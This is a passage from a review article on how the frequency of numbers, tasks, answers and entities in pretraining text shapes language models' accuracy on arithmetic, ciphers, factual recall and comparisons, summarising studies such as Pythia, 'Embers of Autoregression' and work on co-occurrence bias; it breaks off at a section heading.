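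Razeghi and colleagues paired every first number with the same 50 second numbers, so common first numbers were not paired with easier second numbers. They also averaged over five sets of examples, which reduced the effect of a prompt that happened to work well. Their main analysis does not compare numbers of equal length, separate round numbers from others, or adjust for the length of the answer or the number of tokens. They also did not retrain a model with the frequencies changed.

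Writing the same sums in different forms holds the size of the numbers constant. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests 13 models on arithmetic in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words. The numbers were no larger in Italian, so something about the written form must have caused the drop. Sums spelled out in Italian are presumably very rare in training text, which fits a frequency effect. But number words also take more steps to interpret, and the comparison doesn't use corpus counts.

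### The same test during training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the multiplication test on models that differ only in size and were trained on the same text in the same order. For each checkpoint, they counted how often each number appeared in the text the model had seen so far. The table gives the gap by first number when the prompt includes four solved examples.

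| Parameters | After 13,000 steps | After 65,000 steps | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 12.6 | 34.4 | 66.0 |
| 12 billion | 13.2 | 47.0 | 75.6 |

The gap was small in the small models because they could hardly do arithmetic, but it grew throughout training in the two larger models. Biderman and colleagues describe the link between frequency and accuracy as an emergent property of larger models. The widening gap may equally be the first half of the pattern that Smith and colleagues' formula predicts for references, in which the gap widens before it closes.

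The Pythia results show that the gap is not peculiar to GPT-J, but they don't remove the confounds. Comparing checkpoints doesn't control for the size of the numbers, so a model that learned the easier products of small numbers first would show the same growth.

In the same paper, Biderman and colleagues studied gender bias by repeating the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and measured bias fell. Researchers could use a similar method to test whether frequency itself affects multiplication accuracy, by repeating a stretch of training with extra text about a few uncommon numbers and then testing multiplication.

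### How models represent numbers

Rare numbers might also be hard for a model because it has learned them imprecisely. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the model. Earlier researchers had tried to read a number's value from its embedding and mostly failed, which suggested that models represent quantity only roughly.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that the probes had been at fault. Number embeddings follow a wave pattern. For example, a component that rises and falls once every ten numbers would carry information about the last digit. Slower waves would carry information about the number's rough size, and enough waves together identify the number exactly.

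The researchers built this pattern into a probe and tested it on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. The probe identified numbers left out of its training almost perfectly for nearly every model. The exception was the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose embeddings hardly follow the wave pattern even though it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. The probe's accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings.

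In Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, the probe misread only the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only the number 4 could be an operand in the addition test, which used numbers from 1 to 499. It appears in 0.4% of the possible pairs, but misread numbers were involved in 4.6% of the model's errors. For subtraction, misread numbers were no more common among the errors than among the questions. In the OLMo 2 models, misread numbers were involved in 9 to 41% of errors, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many questions contained such numbers.

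Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the four embeddings to fit the pattern. The error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is causal evidence that an imprecise embedding can produce wrong sums, although it comes from four numbers in one model.

It gives little support to the idea that rarity makes embeddings imprecise. The researchers did not count how often each number appears in the training text, but 0 and 4 must be among the most common numbers in any corpus. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise another possible explanation for zero in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They suspect that their improved probe has a blind spot there.

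Štefánik and colleagues found the same wave pattern throughout the models' layers, in both arithmetic problems and ordinary sentences. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they shifted its activations towards the pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. The researchers had to supply the right answer, but the result confirms that the model's output depends on these patterns.

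GPT-J's results on the decades task also suggest that its trouble with other products arose mostly in the calculation. A model that can add a zero to both common and uncommon numbers must be able to tell those numbers apart.

### Larger numbers in word problems

In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues revived the argument that language models are not reasoning if changing the numbers in a problem lowers their accuracy. For their test, GSM-Symbolic, they took 100 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell across 25 models, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

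Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of these models again, using a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others. The drop was significant in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied this. The share of numbers below a given value differed between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points.

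To test whether this mattered, they gave each problem a score:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The sum includes the whole numbers written as digits in the problem, so a problem containing 20 and 500 scores 1.3 + 2.7 = 4. With the original prompt, a higher score predicted lower accuracy in four of the eight models. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the score, the difference between old and new versions was no longer significant in four models, including three of the four in which a higher score had predicted lower accuracy.

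Długosz and colleagues then asked the models to write a short program for each problem, which a computer ran. The effect of large numbers was no longer significant in any of the eight models. The models could still set up the problems, so large numbers had mainly interfered with the calculation. Długosz and colleagues do not think such failures should count as reasoning errors. However, the range of numbers they tested is modest, and they note that Shrestha and colleagues found in 2025 that much larger values often disrupted the choice of steps as well.

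This supports the objection that number size, which Razeghi and colleagues did not separate from frequency, lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that frequency is irrelevant. Długosz and colleagues partly justify their score by assuming that larger numbers are rarer in training data, but they did not count how often numbers appear in a corpus, so the score combines length with presumed rarity. The eight models were also chosen because their accuracy had dropped, and all have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

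### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Razeghi's test on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which relates entity counts to OLMo 2's answers, but it tests comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger, rather than arithmetic.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digit frequencies in OLMo 2's corpus closely follow Benford's law. Under this law, a number begins with digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. They wrote arithmetic questions whose correct answers contain all ten digits equally often and tested six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The models produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and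 the first wrong digit in an answer was skewed even more strongly towards small values.

Switching off a few neurons that favoured small digits corrected some of the errors. This shows that the neurons contribute to the errors, but it doesn't show that digit frequencies in the training text caused them to favour small digits. Shao and colleagues counted digits in one model's corpus and tested other models. Their result concerns how likely a model is to write a particular answer, whereas Razeghi's main measure concerns the numbers in the question.

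Recent models make so few errors on easy sums that there is little room for an accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports addition accuracies of 98.5 to 100% for Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In tests by Kadlčík and colleagues, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 0.24% of additions wrong. Even if all those errors fell on the least frequent tenth of first numbers, the gap would be only 2.4 points, compared with 16.8 for GPT-J on smaller numbers. Whether there is a gap on harder tasks, such as multiplying long numbers without a calculator, remains an open question.

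The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, would suit a new test of whether a number's frequency affects arithmetic accuracy. It gets 22% of additions wrong, so a difference in accuracy between common and rare numbers could show up. Its corpus is public and every number below 1,000 is a single token, so researchers could compare three-digit numbers of similar size that differ only in how often they occur.

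## Common and rare tasks, inputs and answers

Razeghi's main counts are of the numbers in a question. A model's performance on a task may also depend on how often the task appears in its training text and how common the correct answer is as a piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested these effects separately in *Embers of Autoregression*. Task probability is the chance that a random sample of text illustrates the task. Input probability is the probability of the text the model receives, and output probability is the probability of the text it should produce.

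They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Most tasks have a single correct answer that a short procedure always finds, so none of these probabilities should matter. The researchers mostly used plain prompts, without asking for step-by-step reasoning, because they wanted to compare conditions rather than find each model's best score.

### One cipher, two shifts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is rare. "Dante" becomes "Qnagr" with a shift of 13 and "Pmzfq" with a shift of 12. A reader can decode either one by numbering the letters from 1 to 26, subtracting the shift, and adding 26 if the result is below 1.

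| Decoded letter | Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| D (4) | Q: 17 − 13 = 4 | P: 16 − 12 = 4 |
| a (1) | n: 14 − 13 = 1 | m: 13 − 12 = 1 |
| n (14) | a: 1 − 13 + 26 = 14 | z: 26 − 12 = 14 |
| t (20) | g: 7 − 13 + 26 = 20 | f: 6 − 12 + 26 = 20 |
| e (5) | r: 18 − 13 = 5 | q: 17 − 12 = 5 |

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, so anyone who can decode one can decode the others. Of 100 ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and about half with a shift of 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in C4, where a shift of 13 occurs over 100 times as often as a shift of 12.

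A model that shifts letters in the wrong direction still decodes rot-13 correctly, because 13 is half of 26 and moving forward or backward gives the same letter. Shifts of 1 and 3 don't have this advantage, but GPT-4 handled them even better. Small shifts aren't easier in general, since GPT-4 decoded only 2% of the sentences with a shift of 2.

McCoy and colleagues found similar differences between common and rare versions of other tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

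| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin (ending "-ay") | 39 | Same rule with the invented ending "-uv" | 13 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort them in reverse | 32 |

Some of these pairs are less evenly matched than the ciphers. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so a model may remember some of the answers from weather reports. The second letter of a word may also be harder to extract from a token than the first. The sorting tasks included number sorting as a control. Alphabetical order is mentioned in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers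 about equally well in either direction (82% and 80%), so the difficulty of reverse alphabetical sorting doesn't come from reversing the order.

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, even though rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents from C4. Rot-13 appears mostly in forum posts, while shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain how ciphers work. A model may learn more from an explanation than from a coded message. If so, counting every use of a cipher would be the wrong way to predict how well a model handles it.

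### Why probable answers are easier

The argument for output probability starts from Bayes' rule. When a model chooses an output for a given input,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the input fits a candidate output. The second, the prior, measures how common that output is as text. In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the likelihood alone should determine the answer. But a neural network rarely learns the likelihood perfectly. It also gives some weight to wrong candidates, so the prior can change the answer.

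One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13 the last word is "bjy", while "own" would be "bja". GPT-4 answered "own", and on sentences altered in this way both models produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives "bjy" a likelihood of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", which favours "owl" by 90 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" after "of their", combining the two ratios favours "own" by about 11 to 1. A model that was better at the cipher might reduce the 0.01 to 0.0001, and the combined ratio would then favour "owl" by 9 to 1.

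McCoy and colleagues use the rule to describe the problem a model has to solve, and do not claim that the model computes these two factors. The rule also predicts how task probability and output probability interact. The less a model has been trained on a task, the less certain its likelihood is and the more the prior matters. With a shift of 10, for example, GPT-4 often produced famous lines regardless of the message, including "To be or not to be".

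The researchers varied output probability by taking sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the words to make the least probable set. For the acronyms, they used common and rare words as answers. GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Task | Probable output | Improbable output |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse the order of words | 97 | 53 |
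| Decode Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76 | 67 |

In the article task, improbable outputs also came with improbable inputs, so we can't be certain that output probability caused that result. In the other tasks, the researchers kept the inputs about equally probable.

They also separated the frequency of a number from its size. They picked numbers up to 100 that are at least twice as frequent as a number one or two away, then asked the models to count the items in lists of those lengths and of the rarer neighbouring lengths. The average length was the same in both groups, but accuracy was much higher when the correct count was a common number.

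Input probability mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences into rot-13 and 11% of the least probable ones, but input probability had no significant effect when it reversed words, wrote Pig Latin or formed acronyms. The likely reason is that a procedure applies to any input, familiar or not. Facts about people can't be worked out with such a procedure. When asked for the birthdays of public figures, GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the most mentioned names and 23% for the least mentioned.

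Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison between improbable inputs and improbable answers, because encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 got 51% right when decoding into ordinary English but only 21% when encoding ordinary English, so improbable text was evidently a greater obstacle in the answer than in the question.

### Models that reason before they answer

A model trained to write out intermediate steps could apply the cipher letter by letter, which should make it less uncertain of the answer and so less reliant on its prior. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. The preview did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, and it scored nearly the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks tested.

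Many of those scores were close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to sort began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. With ciphers, it decoded probable sentences about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but decoded less probable sentences better with a shift of 13. The number of tokens o1 used while reasoning hardly differed for three of the five pairs of tasks. However, it used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%).

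Output probability still had a large effect. Accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the same bias can affect each step of the reasoning, because the reasoning is also generated text. They also suggest that the model may be more likely to generate reasoning that ends in a plausible answer.

Reports on later models fit the second explanation. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes tests with ciphers that decode to random strings. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often rejected its decodings because they weren't English words, and ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the same doubts, but it decoded the text after a long chain of reasoning. It then failed to encode a message with a shift of 3, although its intermediate steps were correct.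 *CipherBank* (2025) reports that, with two more complex ciphers, all the models tested made many errors on names, where context helps least.

In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 had to decipher Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts without knowing the key, and it still consistently guessed that the hidden language was English, the most common language. Some reliance on the prior is reasonable here, because a short text in an unknown cipher can have many readings. These later results mostly describe errors and do not compare matched pairs, so they are weaker evidence than the tests on GPT-4 and o1. They suggest that longer reasoning reduces the influence of probable text but does not remove it.

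### The documents behind a calculation

If shifts of 1 and 3 are easier because some texts explain them, then the useful count is how often texts demonstrate a method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that most affected the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pieces of the models' pretraining text, each 512 tokens long.

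An exact ranking would require removing one document at a time and retraining. Influence functions estimate the result instead. Up to its sign, the estimate for document x is

∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the model's loss on the document, ∇f is the gradient of the loss on the answer, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A document ranks high if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable. As a check, the researchers removed highly ranked examples from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

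Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Other documents in the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but they had little influence.

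The most influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show how to solve them. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics that explained the calculation. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap, and neither did control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no calculation.

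Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, so the ranking does not support the idea that reasoning draws on a wider spread of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the difference may be noise.

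The sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple sums, and the overlap between questions of the same type supports their view. But they chose tasks that the models could do at least 80% of the time. GPT-J, which got most multiplication problems wrong, may have relied much more on remembered answers.

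### Translation, trivia and word problems

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared tasks by counting phrases. An n-gram is a run of n words. They paired n-grams from questions with n-grams of similar meaning from the correct answers, such as a phrase and its translation, and counted how often each pair shared a document in the Pile. Dividing this count by the count of the question phrase gives a simple prediction:

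P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both / occurrences of the question phrase

They then measured the rank correlation between this prediction and the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the same answer phrases. A high correlation would mean that the model's probabilities tend to rise with the frequencies in its corpus.

The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, at more than 0.35, and grew with model size. It was weaker for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and fell as the models grew. Within MMLU, it was generally stronger for subjects that depend on knowledge than for those that require calculation or logic. It was not statistically significant for translation or the GSM8K word problems. Larger models also produced more translation pairs that never occurred together in the Pile, so they must have combined what they had learned in new ways.

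Yet models did better on all four tasks when the corpus contained more relevant phrase pairs, at least if they had more than 410 million parameters. Both findings can hold because more French and English text can make a model a better translator without making its word choices follow the counts of particular phrase pairs. For translation, the count is then a rough measure of how much practice the model had, while for trivia it also measures exposure to the answer.

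The result for word problems is less informative because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of them, so Wang and colleagues scored how closely the models' working resembled the correct solution. If a model can't do a task, its answers may show no link with the corpus for that reason alone.

### Questions and answers in the training text

To do well on a test, a model must also handle the form of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

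Around that time, developers began adding material that resembles tests to their pretraining text. The pretraining data for Qwen and a later version of OLMo included instructions with responses, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. To see whether this explained the gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained every model further on the same examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the remaining gap on both tests was half a point, which was not statistically significant.

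Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, helped to isolate the effect of format. Researchers usually score them by which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, and the newer models had no advantage under this method. They scored higher than the older models when the same questions were presented with a list of all the options to choose from. Memorizing the test questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

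Format probably doesn't fully explain the GSM8K result, because models also learn mathematics from 600,000 solved problems. The comparison does show that few-shot prompting has limits, since the five solved examples in every MMLU and GSM8K prompt did not make up for the older models' lack of practice.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) traces when a model learns to use facts in different formats during pretraining. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 steps, answer open questions after 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took 868,000 steps, and judging whether a statement was true took even longer. Sentence completion is closest to ordinary text, so the order is consistent with the model learning more common formats first, but negation may also be harder in itself.

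### How narrow is a procedure?

If a model has learned a procedure well, its skill seems to depend mainly on how common that procedure is in the pretraining data. Cohere's models, for example, could apply one method for calculating slopes to many pairs of points. But the procedure may be very narrow. GPT-4 had seen many ciphers that shift letters by 1 and 3 places but could not handle a shift of 2, so it had apparently learned a few particular ciphers rather than a general rule. Similarly, documents that helped Cohere's models calculate slopes did not generally help them solve equations.

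Some procedural training may carry over more widely. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short first stage on abstract, structured data improved later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. The abstract data contain no terms for the people, places or topics in the later text, so the benefit can't come from repeating those terms.

Word frequencies still affect many benchmarks. Kim and colleagues, whose comparison of corpora came up earlier, also changed the training text directly. They measured how poorly a corpus matches a benchmark by

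−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) and P(w) are the shares of word w in the benchmark and the corpus. They ranked the documents of DCLM, a filtered web corpus, by how much each one improved the match with seven benchmarks of science and everyday knowledge. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from the best-matching 20, 40, 60 or 80% of documents, or from the whole corpus. The stricter the selection, the higher the accuracy on the seven benchmarks, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement. Four other benchmarks showed no such trend, so the selection did not make the models more capable in general. Choosing documents by their words also changes their topics and style, which means that the words themselves may not be the cause.

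Counting procedures directly is much harder than counting words. A search for "reverse alphabetical order" finds texts that name the task but misses unlabeled lists sorted that way. The method for calculating a slope may appear as a JavaScript function in one document and as an exam question in another, with hardly any words shared between them.

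## When a model picks the frequent answer over the true one

Repetition in training text helps a model learn facts, but it also makes common answers more probable even when they are wrong. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) had GPT-J complete "Bell Labs is owned by". It answered Google, but the test's correct answer was Nokia. In the Pile, Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. GPT-J also gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19.

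Kang and Choi call this co-occurrence bias. They tested GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models on facts of 41 relation types and compared them with a simple rule that picks the candidate that appears in the most documents with the subject. When they limited the candidates to answers that occur with the same relation, the rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. The candidate that appears most often with the subject is therefore often the right answer, which explains why a model might learn to rely on co-occurrence.

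In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The figure was 95% for facts whose right answer appears in almost none of the subject's documents. Some of that increase is to be expected, because almost any plausible wrong answer appears with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. But the wrong answers for these facts appeared, on average, in 26% of the documents that mention the subject, so GPT-J was not choosing answers at random.

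Kang and Choi's test can't show whether GPT-J never stored Mitchell's birthplace or stored it too weakly to outweigh the association with London. If GPT-J never stored the birthplace, London is a reasonable guess.

### Estimating cause from counts

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate, without retraining on altered text, how much such counts influence models' answers. They studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. In their example, a model has to complete "Barack Obama was born in", and the city that appears most often with Obama is Chicago, which is not his birthplace.

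They considered three shortcuts. A model might complete a sentence it has memorized word for word. It might name whatever most often accompanies the phrase "was born in", regardless of the person. Or it might name whatever most often accompanies Obama, regardless of the phrase. For each shortcut, they worked out which other variables could distort the comparison and adjusted for them:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

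For the third shortcut, X is whether a name is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that name, and Z is how often the name and subject appear in the same sentence, grouped into five bands. The notation do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than observing it. The researchers compared each subject's most frequent accompanying name with the second most frequent in the same sentence.

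They also wrote 194 altered templates in which the usual answer is unlikely to fit, such as "[X] is not located in [Y]". A model that uses the whole sentence should change its answer, while one that relies on the subject alone will repeat it.

BERT-base was 18.5 percentage points more likely to give a name when that name was the most frequent companion. The effect was 12.4 points for the phrase shortcut and 3 points for memorized sentences. The phrase had a larger effect than the companion only in a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained themselves (16.6 points, against 5.8 for the companion). On the companion test, a model that always answered correctly would have scored only 0.2, and untrained models scored close to zero.

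The companion effect varied between relations. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, it was about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers but only 1.9 for birthplaces, the relation in the Obama example. The estimates also depend on Elazar and colleagues having measured every variable that affects both the counts and the answers, an assumption they acknowledge they can't test. Some errors on the altered sentences may come from trouble with the word "not" rather than from co-occurrence.

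### Learning which country is larger

Chan and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the training text and following the models from the start of training. In their main task, models completed sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. A model that compares areas would answer Brazil, while one that names the more frequent country, or always names the first, would answer France.

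They trained models with 163 million parameters for two passes over about a billion tokens and tested them every 200 steps. At each checkpoint, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices:

P(first country) = σ(a log(c₁/c₂) + b log(v₁/v₂) + k)

Here c₁ and c₂ count how many times the two countries had appeared in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are their areas, and σ is the S-shaped function from Smith and colleagues' formula. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the constant k measures a preference for the first or second position. The researchers then removed one of the three terms at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. If the predictions get much worse, the removed term explains much of the model's behaviour, though this does not show how the model computes its answer.

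Models this small did not learn the comparison from ordinary text, so Chan and colleagues added synthetic sentences that gave the right answer, in four different proportions.

| Share of comparison sentences | What explained the choices early on | What explained them later |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Frequency | Position |
| 0.01% | Frequency | Position |
| 0.1% | Frequency | Position, then area from about step 2,500 |
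| 1% | Frequency | Area, within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was nearly identical in all four cases, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The amount of task data determined what came next. With too little task data, the model settled on a fixed position and stayed there, much as models in Gu's experiments learned almost no biographies when these fell below a certain share of the data. With 1% task data, the model skipped the position phase.

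A model could also pass this test by memorizing the synthetic sentences. Chan and colleagues repeated the 1% run with a fifth of the country pairs left out of those sentences, and area became about as important for the missing pairs as for the others. The model had therefore learned more than a list of pairs, but it could still have learned a ranking of countries from the remaining sentences, which still included every country.

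### What happens when every country is equally common

To test whether uneven frequencies cause the early phase, the researchers trained models on text that mentions countries much more evenly. In the usual mixture, the most mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least mentioned one. When they evened out both the ordinary text and the synthetic sentences, the ratio fell to 11.

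The frequency phase was much weaker when frequencies were even in the ordinary text, and it nearly disappeared when they were even in both the ordinary text and the synthetic sentences. Models trained with even frequencies in both were also the first to begin comparing areas. Results were similar for comparisons of countries' economic output. For people's birth years, the synthetic sentences mattered more, possibly because the ordinary text rarely mentions most people.

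This is good evidence that a Zipfian distribution produces the early shortcut and delays the right method. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers had to select different documents to even out the counts. Using fewer documents about US politics and more about fruit in Madagascar, for example, would change the topics as well as the frequencies. Even the models that learned the task from uneven text remained more accurate through the end of training when the right answer was the more frequent country.

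### The same phases in OLMo 2

Chan and colleagues then looked for the same phases in OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which had trained on ordinary text without added comparisons. When comparing country areas, all four models went through a short frequency phase followed by a position phase. The two smaller models stayed in the position phase. Area began to explain the 13-billion-parameter model's choices after about a trillion tokens and the largest model's after about 400 billion. By the end of the main training stage, the models chose the right country 61%, 65%, 74% and 85% of the time, from smallest to largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

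Accuracy didn't rise steadily. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 68% of the time after 17 billion tokens but only 54% after 26 billion. A switch from naming the more frequent country to naming the first one would explain the drop. Large countries tend to appear more often in text (area and frequency correlate at 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so naming the more frequent country works better than chance, while always naming the first one does not.

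The clearest sign of the shortcut comes from reversed questions. The researchers gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, including films' box-office takings and universities' founding dates, and asked for both the larger and the smaller value. After 9 billion tokens of training, frequency best explained the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The model evidently chose the more frequent name whichever value the question asked for.

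Later phases sometimes did not appear, but those that did mostly came in the same order. The first public checkpoints were saved after billions of tokens of training, so Chan and colleagues also retrained the smallest model for its first 1,000 steps. Frequency was already the strongest factor within 200 steps on most of the nine tasks. Chan and colleagues could observe the phases in the published OLMo 2 models but could not change the corpus, so the causal evidence comes from models with 163 million parameters.

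### Does the effect fade in larger models?

Language models in general depend less on word frequency as they grow. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) measured this using surprisal, −log P(word | preceding words), which is high when a model assigns a word low probability. The paper compared the surprisal of 15,155 words used metaphorically in English texts with how rare each word is.

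In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the rank correlation between a word's surprisal and its rarity in the Pile reached 0.95 after 128 training steps. At that point, the model's predictions followed word counts almost regardless of context. The correlation then fell to 0.61 by the end of training. Among fully trained models, the correlation decreased with size, falling towards 0.4 for the largest.

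This resembles the early frequency phase in the country experiments and fits the idea that models first learn how common words are and later learn when to use them. But a question about an obscure person offers fewer clues to its answer than a sentence usually offers to its next word. A model that makes better use of context may still answer with a common name when the context doesn't help and the model hasn't learned the fact. Momen and Zarrieß also tracked training in only the smallest model.

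Tests on factual answers are less consistent. Kang and Choi found that accuracy still rose with co-occurrence in the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used counts from the Pile because the models' own training data is secret. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tests models on the identifiers of concepts in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. The answers of Pythia-12B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned towards concepts that are common on the web, while GPT-4's did not. Both findings can be true of GPT-4, because a model may be most accurate on common facts without favouring common answers when it is wrong.

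Further training can also strengthen a frequency shortcut. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes such a shortcut in tests of whether one sentence implies another. Rarer words tend to have narrower meanings, so a sentence with a rare word often implies the same sentence with a more common one. For example, "Dante was exiled from Florence" implies "Dante left Florence", but not the reverse. A model can exploit this by comparing word frequencies instead of working out the meaning. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models made more errors when this cue was weak or misleading, and that this tendency was stronger after fine-tuning on inference examples.

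### Famous names as wrong options

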